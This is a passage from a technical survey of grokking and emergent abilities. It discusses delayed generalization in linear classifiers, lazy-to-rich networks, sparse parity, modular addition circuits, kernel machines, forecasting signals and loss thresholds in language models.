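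A curve's steepness depends on how one measures time. Any curve that only rises becomes a straight line if one measures time by the curve's own height, so calling a rise sudden requires a reason for choosing a particular measure. Training steps are a reasonable choice for a single run, because each step usually takes about the same amount of computation.

Plotting training accuracy on the horizontal axis and test accuracy on the vertical axis also removes time from the plot. The curve for the division run stays near the bottom almost to the right-hand edge before turning upwards. A network that learned both sets together would produce a curve near the diagonal. This plot shows that generalization came after fitting, however one measures time, but not how long it took.

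Replacing loss with accuracy is not a change of axis in this sense, because average loss does not generally determine accuracy. Take two questions with two options each. If a model gives the correct options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45, its average loss is 0.40 and its accuracy is 50%. If both probabilities become 0.51, the loss rises to 0.67 and accuracy rises to 100%. A strictly increasing change of scale cannot turn a worse result into a better one, but a change of metric in classification can. The rise in test loss therefore remains under every change of axis but could still disappear under another continuous score.

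## Linear classification and polynomial regression: late loss drops in simple models

A late drop in test loss shows that a model's predictions on unseen examples improved late, but not what changed inside the model. The test loss drops late for different reasons in two models simple enough to analyse mathematically: a linear classifier with fixed features and a small network that has to learn new features before it can generalize.

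### A classifier that fits noise first

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, trained a linear classifier to tell two clusters of points apart. One coordinate has the same size in every point, and its sign gives the label. The other *d* coordinates are random noise. The classifier computes a weighted sum of all the coordinates and predicts the label from the sum's sign.

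The problem becomes simpler if we reverse the sign of every coordinate in the negative cluster and rescale all the points so that the signal is 1. The noise is symmetric around zero, so reversing it makes no difference. Every point should now get a positive output, and the output is

output = *b* + *S* · *x*,

where *b* is the weight on the signal, *S* is the list of weights on the noise coordinates and *x* is the noise in that point. (The paper gives every point a negative label instead, so its *b* has the opposite sign.)

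The classifier can get its training examples right in two ways. A large *b* classifies every point correctly, including unseen ones. Or *S* may happen to make *S* · *x* positive for every training example, which is memorization because the noise in a new point is unrelated to the noise in the training points.

Whether a memorizing *S* exists depends on *λ*, the number of noise coordinates *d* divided by the number of training examples *N*. By Wendel's 1962 theorem, the probability that one exists equals the probability of getting fewer than *d* heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 1,000 examples, this is about 0.08% for 450 noise coordinates, 50% for 500 and 99.9% for 550. The probability switches from 0 to 1 at *λ* = 1/2 more abruptly as the training set grows.

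Above this critical ratio, *b* and *S* both keep growing, and their ratio approaches a constant. Test accuracy levels off below 100%, and the test loss grows without limit. Below the critical ratio, *S* settles at a finite size while *b* keeps growing, so test accuracy approaches 100%. Beck and colleagues ran gradient descent on 40,000 examples with noise five times as large as the signal, and found pronounced grokking only when *λ* was just below 1/2.

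### Why the test loss rises and then falls

For an unseen point, *S* · *x* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *k* = *σ*‖*S*‖, where *σ* is the size of the noise relative to the signal and ‖*S*‖ is the length of *S*. Therefore

test accuracy = Φ(*b* / *k*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The table shows an illustrative course of training. Its last column gives the test loss after the same temperature correction that one could apply in modular arithmetic.

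| Stage | *b* | *k* | Test accuracy | Test loss | Corrected test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | near 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Noise fitted | 0.5 | 4 | 55% | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Later | 4 | 4 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Later still | 8 | 4 | 98% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The test loss rises to 1.5 because the classifier has become confident while still doing little better than guessing. The correction removes this rise completely, so using another continuous score can remove a rise that changing the axis could not. But the late drop remains, because the corrected loss, like accuracy, depends only on *b*/*k*, which stays low until long after the classifier has fitted its training examples.

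The model learns the noise weights first because strong noise produces larger gradients and makes the same weight change affect the output more. Noise five times as large as the signal therefore makes *k* grow 25 times as fast as noise equal in size to the signal would. Just below the critical ratio, *S* alone classifies most training examples correctly. The rest lie close to the boundary, so a small *b* is enough to correct them, but unseen points need a *b* well above *k*.

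The growth of *b* also slows down. Late in training, the gradient shrinks as exp(−*b*), so once *S* has settled,

d*b*/d*t* = *ηC* exp(−*b*), and therefore *b* ≈ log(*ηCt*),

where *η* is the learning rate and *C* is a constant. At this rate, moving from *b* = 4 to *b* = 8, as in the last two rows of the table, requires about 55 times as many training steps in total. On a linear axis, such a rise in accuracy is extremely gradual. The late drop in this model is evidence of a delay but not of a sudden change.

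### How long the delay can be

To calculate the delay, Beck and colleagues replaced the training set with two points on a line, which in the notation used here lie at 1 and −(1 − 2*λ*). The first point pushes *S* up and the second pushes it down. These forces balance at

*S* = log(1 / (1 − 2*λ*)) / (2(1 − *λ*)),

which grows without limit as *λ* approaches 1/2. The closer the data are to allowing perfect memorization, the further *S* goes in the memorizing direction, and the longer *b* takes to catch up.

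If the noise is strong enough for *S* to settle almost at once, then close to the critical ratio the test loss reaches a given low level later than the training loss by a factor of roughly

exp(½ log²(1 − 2*λ*)).

This ratio is about 14 at *λ* = 0.45 and 40,000 at *λ* = 0.495. The formula leaves out a constant factor and holds only for very small losses (Beck and colleagues checked it at a loss of 10⁻⁵⁰). Even so, it shows a clear difference from Levi and colleagues' linear regression model, where only the scoring rule creates the jump and a stricter cutoff brings the ratio of the two times closer to 1. In Beck and colleagues' model, the ratio does not depend on the loss level, so tightening the cutoff cannot shrink it.

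The delay becomes arbitrarily long only if *λ* approaches 1/2 and the noise also becomes very strong. Neither is enough without the other. At *λ* = 0.48, for example, stronger noise made grokking more visible only up to a point. Other details matter too:

- With plain gradient descent, test accuracy starts to rise immediately, unlike in modular arithmetic. With the Adam optimizer and *λ* = 0.495, it stayed at 50% for a long time first, even with noise no larger than the signal.
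- The starting values of *b* and *S* can determine whether the test loss rises before it falls.
- If the signal coordinate is itself slightly noisy, generalization is still late, but test accuracy stops short of 100% and the test loss eventually climbs again.

*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) raised the critical ratio to 1 in the same setup by adding a penalty on the classifier's outputs. At *λ* = 0.7, the original classifier overfits permanently, but the penalized one overfits at first and then generalizes, after a delay that grows as the penalty gets weaker.

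Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near a boundary between memorizing and generalizing. They note that Power and colleagues saw it most clearly when the training set was barely large enough. This is suggestive, but they have not shown that modular arithmetic has the same kind of boundary.

The classifier has no hidden layer, and its features are the fixed input coordinates. It moves from relying on noise to relying on the signal by changing the balance between two sets of weights, so grokking in loss does not require feature learning.

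### A network that has to learn features

Kumar and colleagues used a small network for which the initial features are not enough. The inputs are lists of *D* random numbers, and the correct answer is

*y* = ½(*β* · *x*)²,

where *β* is a fixed direction that the network has to discover. The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a list of weights *w* and computes *φ*(*w* · *x*), where

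*φ*(*h*) = *h* + (*ε*/2)*h*².

The network's output is *α* times the average over the hidden units. Only the hidden weights change during training.

In lazy training, the network behaves like a linear model whose features depend on its starting weights. In the paper's appendix, the calculated learning speed of such a model is proportional to 1/*D* for linear functions of the input and to 2*ε*²/*D*² for the quadratic functions that this task mostly needs. With *D* = 100 and *ε* = 0.5, the model learns linear functions 200 times as fast as quadratic ones.

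Linear functions are useless here because *y* is the same for *x* and −*x*, while a linear function changes sign. But with a limited number of training examples, a linear function can match some of the answers by chance. The network therefore reduces its training loss by learning a linear function that worsens its predictions on unseen inputs.

The test loss splits exactly into three terms that show this process. Let *w̄* be the average of the hidden units' weight lists, and let *M* be the average of *ww*ᵀ, a *D* × *D* table of the products of each unit's weights. If *A* = *αεM* − *ββ*ᵀ, then

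test loss = ¼(Tr *A* / *D*)² + ‖*A*‖² / (2*D*²) + *α*²‖*w̄*‖² / *D*.

Here Tr *A* is the sum of the diagonal entries of *A*, and ‖*A*‖² is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The first term measures whether the weights have the right overall size, the second whether they point along *β*, and the third how much of the output is linear. In Kumar and colleagues' run, the third term grew first and raised the test loss. At around 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to line up with *β*, the linear part shrank, and then the test loss fell.

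### Three conditions for the delay

The output scale *α* controls how lazy the training is. If *α* is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the training examples, so the features hardly change while the training loss falls. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by *α*² so that the output would initially change at the same speed for every *α*. With an *α* ten times as large, the weights initially move a tenth as fast. A larger *α* therefore delays feature learning without slowing the early fit to the training data.

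Increasing *α* lengthened the delay continuously, and with a small *α* the two losses fell together. Final test loss was also worse with a large *α*. In the limit of a very large *α*, the network keeps its initial features and its final performance is poor. This poor performance is the best evidence that the late improvement in this task comes from new features.

The delay also depends on how well the initial features align with the target. A smaller *ε* makes quadratic functions harder to learn with those features and lengthens the delay. Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of alignment by replacing the correct answers with other functions, ranked from easiest to hardest to learn with the initial features. The network generalized immediately on the first function, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

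Grokking requires an intermediate amount of training data. With its initial features, the network needs on the order of *D*² examples to learn the target, but with feature learning it needs only on the order of *D*. Between these two sizes, it can generalize only by changing its features. With 50 examples the network failed to generalize, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

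All this happened with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and the overall size of the weights grew during training. The same was true of the paper's run on modular addition. *Omnigrok*'s explanation, that weight decay gradually shrinks weights that started too large, therefore cannot explain every case of grokking. Kumar and colleagues argue that large starting weights cause delays by making training lazier, and they removed the delay on *Omnigrok*'s handwritten-digit task by reducing *α* without changing the size of the starting weights.

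Weight decay may still help by forcing the features to change. In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising *α* from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

### How far the lazy-to-rich account reaches

That transformer also shows a limit of the account, because its training departed from the lazy approximation early, well before it generalized. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the move from lazy training to feature learning (which they call rich training) is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. They also give no formula for the length of the delay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives one for a class of networks trained on squared error with weight decay. After the network fits its training data, feature learning takes a time proportional to 1/(*ηγ*), where *γ* is the strength of weight decay. If weight decay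 is too strong, either the features do not grow or the network cannot fit its training data.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) disputes that networks switch between a lazy and a rich regime. It distinguishes a network's final layer (the readout) from the layers below, which produce the representation. In several standard grokking tasks, the representation improved gradually from early in training, while the readout adapted to the training examples much faster. This finding undermines a sharp division between the two regimes, but it is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' view that useful features arrive after the network has fitted its training data.

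In both simple models, the delay appears in loss as well as accuracy, but only Kumar and colleagues' network changes its representation. A researcher can tell such cases apart by holding the features fixed and checking whether the model still generalizes. Beck and colleagues' classifier does, but Kumar and colleagues' network does so only with much more data.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyses a model that lies between the two. As in Beck and colleagues' setup, each point has one signal coordinate and many noise coordinates. But the weight on the signal is the product of two trainable numbers, *u* and *v*, and the model trains on squared error. If the signal is weak, the noise weights settle quickly and the signal weight grows slowly.

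The product changes the shape of the rise because *u* grows faster as *v* gets larger, and vice versa, so the signal weight grows roughly exponentially at first. Test accuracy again depends on the ratio of signal to noise in the output. Raising accuracy from 55% to 95% requires this ratio to grow 13-fold, which takes the same time however small the signal weight was at the start. A smaller starting weight only lengthens the plateau, so the rise can be short compared with the plateau even on a linear time axis.

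The loss also shows the delay. With 400 examples and 360 noise coordinates, as in one of the paper's experiments, the paper's approximations imply that the training error first falls from 1 to about 0.1 while the test error rises from 1 to about 10. Both then stay almost level until the signal weight starts growing rapidly. This pattern doesn't require weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents generalization. With a signal of size 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 kept test accuracy from reaching 95%.

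The paper suggests that the lazy-to-rich transition may come from a similar separation between a fast process and a slow one. If so, the way two weights multiply can make the loss plateau and then rise quickly, even when the input features never change.

### Artifacts of the metric and artifacts of the setup

Some critics call grokking an artifact in a different sense. They argue that it results from a poor training setup, which lets a model memorize its examples first and has just enough regularization to correct this later. With a well-tuned setup, they argue, the model would generalize from the start.

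Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking typically appears on small algorithmic datasets, and that researchers have had to induce it on other kinds of data with greatly inflated starting weights. Xu and colleagues likewise call grokking "a consequence of specific training conditions" and show how to remove the delay by adjusting those conditions.

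Some of the setups are contrived. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced grokking in linear regression with only two training examples and three misleading extra inputs. They started the weight on the useful input at 0.0005 and the other three weights at 0.9. But they also saw late generalization with typical starting values in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models without neural features.

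Jeffares and van der Schaar list the choice of metric alongside these points, but it is a separate objection. Researchers can expose a metric artifact by rescoring the same predictions, but they have to train another model to test for a setup artifact. Even if the new model generalizes immediately, the original model still gave bad answers for a long time before it gave good ones.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, reducing *α* removes the delay by changing when the network learns useful features, which changes its predictions during training. The delay shrinks continuously as *α* falls, and this is evidence that *α* has a causal effect on it. The delay's dependence on *α* does not make it an artifact of the metric.

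A setup that delays generalization can still produce a better model. In the polynomial task, networks with a smaller *ε* generalized later but ended with a lower test loss, because their initial features were poor and they had to learn better ones.

The objection to the setup is much stronger as a claim about how common or important grokking is. Beck and colleagues' model needs a narrow range of *λ* to produce a long delay, and Kumar and colleagues' network needs lazy training and the right amount of data. Results from such settings may not carry over to carefully tuned models. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept this but still think grokking is worth studying as a test of general theories about how networks learn. For instance, a theory that ties generalization to shrinking weights has to explain why Kumar and colleagues' network generalized while its weights grew.

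A researcher can also mistake the cause of a real delay. Chou and colleagues re-examine the handwritten-digit example from *Omnigrok* and attribute its late generalization to an unusual training recipe. The representation got worse early in training, and the readout was poorly matched to it. They therefore call the example spurious, whereas Kumar and colleagues use the same task as evidence for their lazy-to-rich account. Both groups accept that test accuracy rose late, but they disagree about why.

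## Parity and modular addition: smooth internal measures beneath a flat test loss

A network could still be improving steadily while its test loss stays flat and then drops. Its weights change at every training step, and some quantity computed from them might improve smoothly through the whole plateau. Jeffares and van der Schaar take grokking as a reason to look for internal measures that capture the "true, steady, underlying improvement". If the steady quantity is the true one, the late drop in test loss is only a distorted measure of it, and grokking dissolves after all. Researchers have found such quantities in a parity task, a transformer and a kernel machine.

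### Sparse parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity. Each input is a string of *n* numbers that are either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of *k* of them. The network has to find out which *k* numbers matter. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that used two of the three relevant numbers and one wrong one would do no better than chance.

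In the main experiments, the networks saw fresh examples at every step and had no fixed training set to memorize, so these runs show a jump in performance without a delay between memorization and generalization. For almost every type of network, loss and error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. The exceptions were two of the wider networks with a polynomial activation function, where the error fell steadily from the start. When Barak and colleagues trained on a small fixed sample with weight decay instead, the networks overfitted first and generalized late, as in grokking.

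In a million runs, none succeeded near the start, as some would have if the network spent the plateau searching blindly for the right inputs. Runs that began with the same weights also finished at similar times, even though they saw different examples, which is further evidence against a blind search.

Barak and colleagues show that, from the first step, the average gradient is larger on the weights of relevant inputs than on those of irrelevant ones. They consider a single unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient on a weight depends on how well the correct answer, multiplied by that weight's input, correlates with the sign of the sum of all the inputs. Multiplying the answer by a relevant input cancels that input and leaves the product of the other *k* − 1 relevant inputs. Multiplying it by an irrelevant input gives a product of *k* + 1 inputs, which correlates less with the sign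 of the sum. For 51 inputs, two of them relevant, the average gradient is 0.056 in size on a relevant weight and 0.0011 on an irrelevant one.

A second idealized network shows why the error barely changes in the meantime. It splits the inputs into *k* groups with one relevant input in each, computes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. With three groups of 101 inputs each and all weights starting at 1, training on average changes only the three relevant weights, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. All three therefore follow *w* = 1/(1 − *t*), if time is scaled so that they become infinite at *t* = 1. The other 100 inputs in each group add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to that group's sum.

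| Time | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 49.97% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.5% |

In this example the error first falls to 49% at about *t* = 0.71. Barak and colleagues prove that, for three or more groups, the share of training spent with error above 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

The arithmetic resembles Schaeffer and colleagues' account of exact match. Each sum gradually predicts its relevant input better, but the network's advantage over guessing depends on the product of three such improvements. In GPT-3's addition, the multiplication came from the scoring rule, which a researcher can change, whereas here it comes from the task, because one wrong factor reverses the answer.

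Part of the plateau still comes from the test's limited resolution. Barak and colleagues checked success on batches of 8,192 examples, where chance alone shifts the error by about half a percentage point, so an advantage of 0.2 points would be too small to detect. A much larger test would reveal it, as extra attempts revealed rare successes in language models, but the curve would still steepen sharply near the end.

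Barak and colleagues recorded the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew gradually while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it behaved differently in networks trained on pure noise.

### Addition modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights of their transformer how it adds. It represents each number as an angle, as a clock does. At a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113. Adding the angles for *a* and *b* gives the angle for their sum, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping round. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score proportional to

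cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113),

which is largest for the correct answer.

A single frequency can barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, this wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct one 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the finished network's outputs, it did no better than chance, and when they instead removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%.

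This analysis gives two progress measures. Both start by rewriting the logits for all 12,769 pairs of numbers as a sum of waves.

- Restricted loss keeps only the waves that the algorithm uses at the five key frequencies, plus a constant, and measures the loss of what is left. It estimates how well the network would do with the Fourier algorithm alone.
- Excluded loss removes those waves, keeps the rest and measures the loss on the training pairs. It estimates how well the network could answer them by memorization alone.

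The two measures divide the plateau and the drop into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the training loss stays low while the excluded loss rises. The network therefore still gives correct answers on the training data, but relies less on memorization and more on the Fourier algorithm. This is direct evidence that grokking involves a change in how the network works.

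Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup, after the algorithm has formed. Until then, leftover memorization causes wrong answers on unseen pairs. Suppose the algorithm raises the correct answer's logit by 6, but leftover memorization raises a wrong answer's logit by 10. The network gives the wrong answer, although the restricted loss is only about 0.25. The Fourier algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay removes the leftover memorization once the algorithm can answer the training pairs correctly.

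Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from gradual amplification of the algorithm "rather than being a sudden shift". Their restricted and excluded losses support this for the algorithm's formation, but cleanup looks less gradual, even by internal measures. During cleanup, the sum of squared weights fell sharply and the weights quickly became concentrated on fewer frequencies. A researcher tracking only those two quantities would have reported a fairly sudden internal change at the same time as the drop in test loss.

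### A kernel machine with zero training loss

A kernel machine predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used one to learn addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Each input *x* is a list of 122 numbers, all zero except for a one that marks the first operand and a one that marks the second. The similarity of two inputs is

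(*x*ᵀ*Mx*′)²,

where *M* is a matrix that determines how much each combination of entries counts.

At the start *M* is the identity matrix. Two identical pairs then have a similarity of 4, two pairs that share one number in the same position have a similarity of 1, and all others have 0. These values contain no information about whether two pairs have the same sum. The method, called a Recursive Feature Machine, improves *M* by repeating three steps:

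1. It solves a set of linear equations to find a predictor that reproduces every training answer exactly.
2. It measures how the predictor's outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. If *J* is the table of these derivatives for one training example, the gradient matrix *G* is the average of *JJ*ᵀ over all of them.
3. It replaces *M* with the square root of *G*, which gives more weight to the combinations of entries that affected the outputs most, and returns to the first step.

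The fit was exact, so training loss was zero and training accuracy was 100% at every iteration. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations while test loss stayed flat and high. Both then changed rapidly until test accuracy reached 100%. Training used no gradient descent or weight decay, so this transition cannot be explained by shrinking weights or optimizer quirks.

Gromov's loss curve did not show whether the output for the correct answer had been improving steadily. Mallinar and colleagues plotted the error of that output separately, and it also stayed flat for about eight iterations before falling together with the total loss.

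Meanwhile, diagonal stripes formed in the block of *M* that links the first operand to the second. The entries along each diagonal became more nearly equal, until the block was circulant, meaning that each entry depended only on the difference between its row and column numbers, modulo 61. A circulant block helps with addition because it makes the similarity of (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′) depend on *b* − *a*′ and *b*′ − *a*, which are equal exactly when the two pairs have the same sum.

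Mallinar and colleagues tracked the stripes with a measure called the circulant deviation. They sum the variation along each diagonal of the block, treating a diagonal that wraps round the edge as one, and divide by the sum of the squared entries. Perfect stripes give zero. The deviation fell almost linearly over the first ten iterations, most of which lie on the plateau. For multiplication and division, the stripes appear only when the numbers are reordered by their exponents as powers of 2, which turns multiplication into addition.

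Two experiments suggest that the stripes matter. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant block, an ordinary kernel machine generalized without the three-step loop. Forcing *M* to have stripes throughout the loop made the machine grok sooner.

They then tested a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained with squared error on half of the table. Again, neither the total test loss nor the loss on the correct output improved at first. They report that for five to ten epochs the internal measures improved while the test loss did not. The results only partly matched those from the kernel machine, because for addition and subtraction the circulant deviation itself started to improve late. A second measure, the similarity between the current gradient matrix and the final one, rose almost linearly at first for all four operations.

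Mallinar and colleagues use these results to argue against Schaeffer and colleagues that such transitions are not generally "a mirage", because no standard measure of performance, continuous or discontinuous, predicts them. They take the critique to extend to training time, and their results answer that version of it but do not address its original claims about model size. They also report a case in which the critique may hold. When they varied the amount of training data, test accuracy rose steeply at about 25% of the table, but the test loss improved gradually.

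They also conclude, against Kumar and colleagues, that the lazy-to-rich transition cannot explain grokking in general. The kernel machine's features improve from the first iterations, so it has no lazy phase followed by a rich one. The transition could still explain grokking on the polynomial task, where Kumar and colleagues delayed generalization by making training lazier.

### What a smooth internal measure can refute

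Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers that GPT-3 had already given. If the edit distance of those answers falls steadily, the answers are getting closer to correct. The stripes in *M*, however, are a pattern in the weights. When they improve and the error on the correct output stays the same, the model is no closer to giving correct answers than before.

In Barak's hurdle comparison, the athlete jumped higher every week, and a coach could have measured the improvement. Suppose instead that the athlete's muscles grew every week but the jumps stayed the same height for months. The muscle growth might explain a later leap, but the jumps would not have been improving all along.

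Restricted loss is a harder case because it uses only the network's logits, not its weights. It still differs from rescoring in two ways. It removes part of the output before computing the loss, so it scores answers the network never gave. And because the waves span the whole table, the filtered answer to an unseen pair depends partly on the outputs for training pairs.

Even so, a falling restricted loss during the plateau shows that the outputs already contained information about the correct answers. Someone who knew the five frequencies could have extracted better answers than the network gave. This weakens any claim that the network had learned nothing about addition until its test loss fell, but it does not make the late improvement in the unfiltered answers an artifact, because nobody knew during the plateau which frequencies to keep.

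Internal measures can change smoothly while behaviour changes abruptly. In the parity table, the relevant weights double repeatedly while the error hardly moves, and then the error collapses. The internal measures do challenge the idea that the mechanism changes suddenly. Zhao recommends speaking of a phase transition only when an internal quantity tracks the mechanism, and not on the basis of final accuracy alone. By that standard, a steep test curve is not enough to call the formation of the Fourier algorithm a phase transition.

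### Whether a smooth measure always exists

A smooth measure is in one sense easy to find, because training usually changes the weights in small steps, so many functions of them change gradually. Similarity to the finished model has the further advantage that it must end at its maximum, whatever happens during training.

Gu and colleagues formally define "progress measure" so broadly that even the step number qualifies. Their definition includes any function of the parameters and the step number, as long as some rule converts its value into 1 when the phenomenon occurs and 0 when it does not. If a network groks at step 10,000, the rule is "step 10,000 or later". Barak and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the measure to predict when training will succeed.

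*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) describes a task where the kinds of measures that worked in these experiments do not reveal progress on the plateau. A network has to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. In one run it fitted its training set at epoch 375 but did not reach 95% test accuracy until about epoch 9,600.

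Lin and Wang adapted the earlier measures to this task and applied them to four runs. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did, even though the task should have strongly favoured it, because the rule is a simple checkerboard pattern that Lin and Wang knew in advance. The weights' distance from their starting values levelled off long before generalization. The trace of the correct rule in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until the test loss fell.

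They did find an early change by disturbing the training. At many points on the plateau, they raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalized. Early in the plateau, this shift in timing had no consistent relation to the size of the disturbance. Starting about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, raising the weight decay made the network generalize sooner and lowering it made the network generalize later, in proportion to the change.

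So the network was changing during the plateau, although the static measures hardly moved. Other static measures might have detected the change, since Lin and Wang tried only a few. They also chose runs with long plateaus and sharp rises, which only 105 of 1,000 runs had. Their own method cannot warn of generalization in advance, because each measurement requires training the disturbed network until it generalizes.

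The measures that do move early usually have a similar problem. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies, and they say they cannot predict when the transition will come. Mallinar and colleagues call their measures, and several earlier ones, "a posteriori" because each requires either the trained model or an understanding of its solution. For multiplication, a researcher who didn't think to reorder the numbers would have seen no stripes. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective.

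This limits how much the measures support the critique. Unpredictability was one of the two properties by which Schaeffer and colleagues defined emergence, and a curve that researchers can draw only after the transition does not make the transition predictable.

### Measures that need no finished model

Several studies from 2026 look for signals that a researcher could compute while the network is still on the plateau. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, uses the network's second-to-last layer and divides the separation between the centres of different answer classes by the scatter within each class. The alarm triggers when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its early value. On modular arithmetic and permutation composition, the alarm came before grokking by 9% to 73% of the training budget. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) instead uses a geometric property of the loss.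 Its alarm requires both a tenfold rise and a fixed minimum, because a signal that starts near zero can rise tenfold through noise alone.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) goes further and predicts how long a network still has to train before it groks. Its measure explained about half of the variation in the remaining time. On average, the prediction became accurate to within 20% about 12,000 steps before grokking, roughly half of the training budget, but a forecaster would not have known at that point that it was accurate. The formula was also fitted only to runs that grokked, so its fit cannot show how often the measure would predict grokking in runs that never grok.

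Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured how periodic a network's hidden units become as it learns modular addition. Periodicity rose before generalization, as expected of a network building a Fourier algorithm. But it also rose in every network that never grokked, so it cannot serve as an early warning of grokking.

They also tested whether a fall in effective rank, a popular internal measure, helps cause grokking. The effective rank of a weight matrix is roughly the number of directions it uses substantially, and it falls when networks grok. Their transformers took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, and the steepest fall came about 900 steps after that point. Forcing a low rank from the start did not speed up grokking, and when they limited the rank of the layer that represents the input numbers, 15 of 20 runs failed to grok.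 In the kernel machine, by contrast, imposing stripes did make generalization happen earlier.

The choice of measure even affects whether the internal change seems to come before or after the behavioural one. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the effective rank of a network's number representations kept falling for more than 10,000 steps after generalization. Truong contrasts this with another researcher's measure of Fourier structure, which reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. There is no reason to prefer either quantity as the measure of the network's "true" progress unless an intervention links it to the network's answers.

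Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran the strictest test so far, fixing each forecasting rule in advance, scoring it on new runs and counting how often it raised an alarm in networks that never generalized. The results on 466 grokking runs were mixed. One forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning for networks learning handwritten digits, but it failed when Howe changed the training method. In modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms below 5%, because some networks that had built the right structure but were blocked from generalizing showed more apparent progress than networks about to generalize.

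A measure that needed no labels looked impressive at first, giving 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed its planned confirmation, raising false alarms on new runs. It had mostly been detecting which networks Howe had interfered with, not which were about to generalize. Howe did forecast the formation of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences, but earlier research had already identified a component that forms before them.

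## Language models: transitions that remain under continuous metrics

In modular arithmetic, the late improvement appears in test loss as well as accuracy, whereas a continuous score of GPT-3's sums improves throughout the apparent plateau. Other transitions in language models remain under a continuous score, some between models and some within a single training run. Most of them lack another feature of grokking, a long period before the transition in which the model has already fitted its training examples.

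### A threshold in the pre-training loss

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. The pre-training loss is the average cross-entropy on that text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots test scores against this loss instead of model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

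Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. Those four benchmarks were MMLU and C-Eval, large sets of four-option exam questions in English and Chinese, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and its Chinese translation.

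Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option started to rise only at the same threshold. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors on all four options, began to improve earlier, as we would expect if the metric-artifact critique were right. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average (lower is better), and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as evidence of ability, and their models scored below 0.75 only after the threshold.

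Du and colleagues make the same objection to the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA. They estimate that guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on those tasks, and that only the largest model did better. If so, the smaller models were only approaching chance performance. The estimate assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from the size of the scores.

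A Brier score no better than 0.75, the score for uniform guessing among four options, does not by itself show that a model performs at chance. A model that always puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2, which is worse than guessing, even though its accuracy is well above the 25% expected by chance. Du and colleagues' argument works for MMLU and C-Eval because accuracy and the probability of the correct option were also flat.

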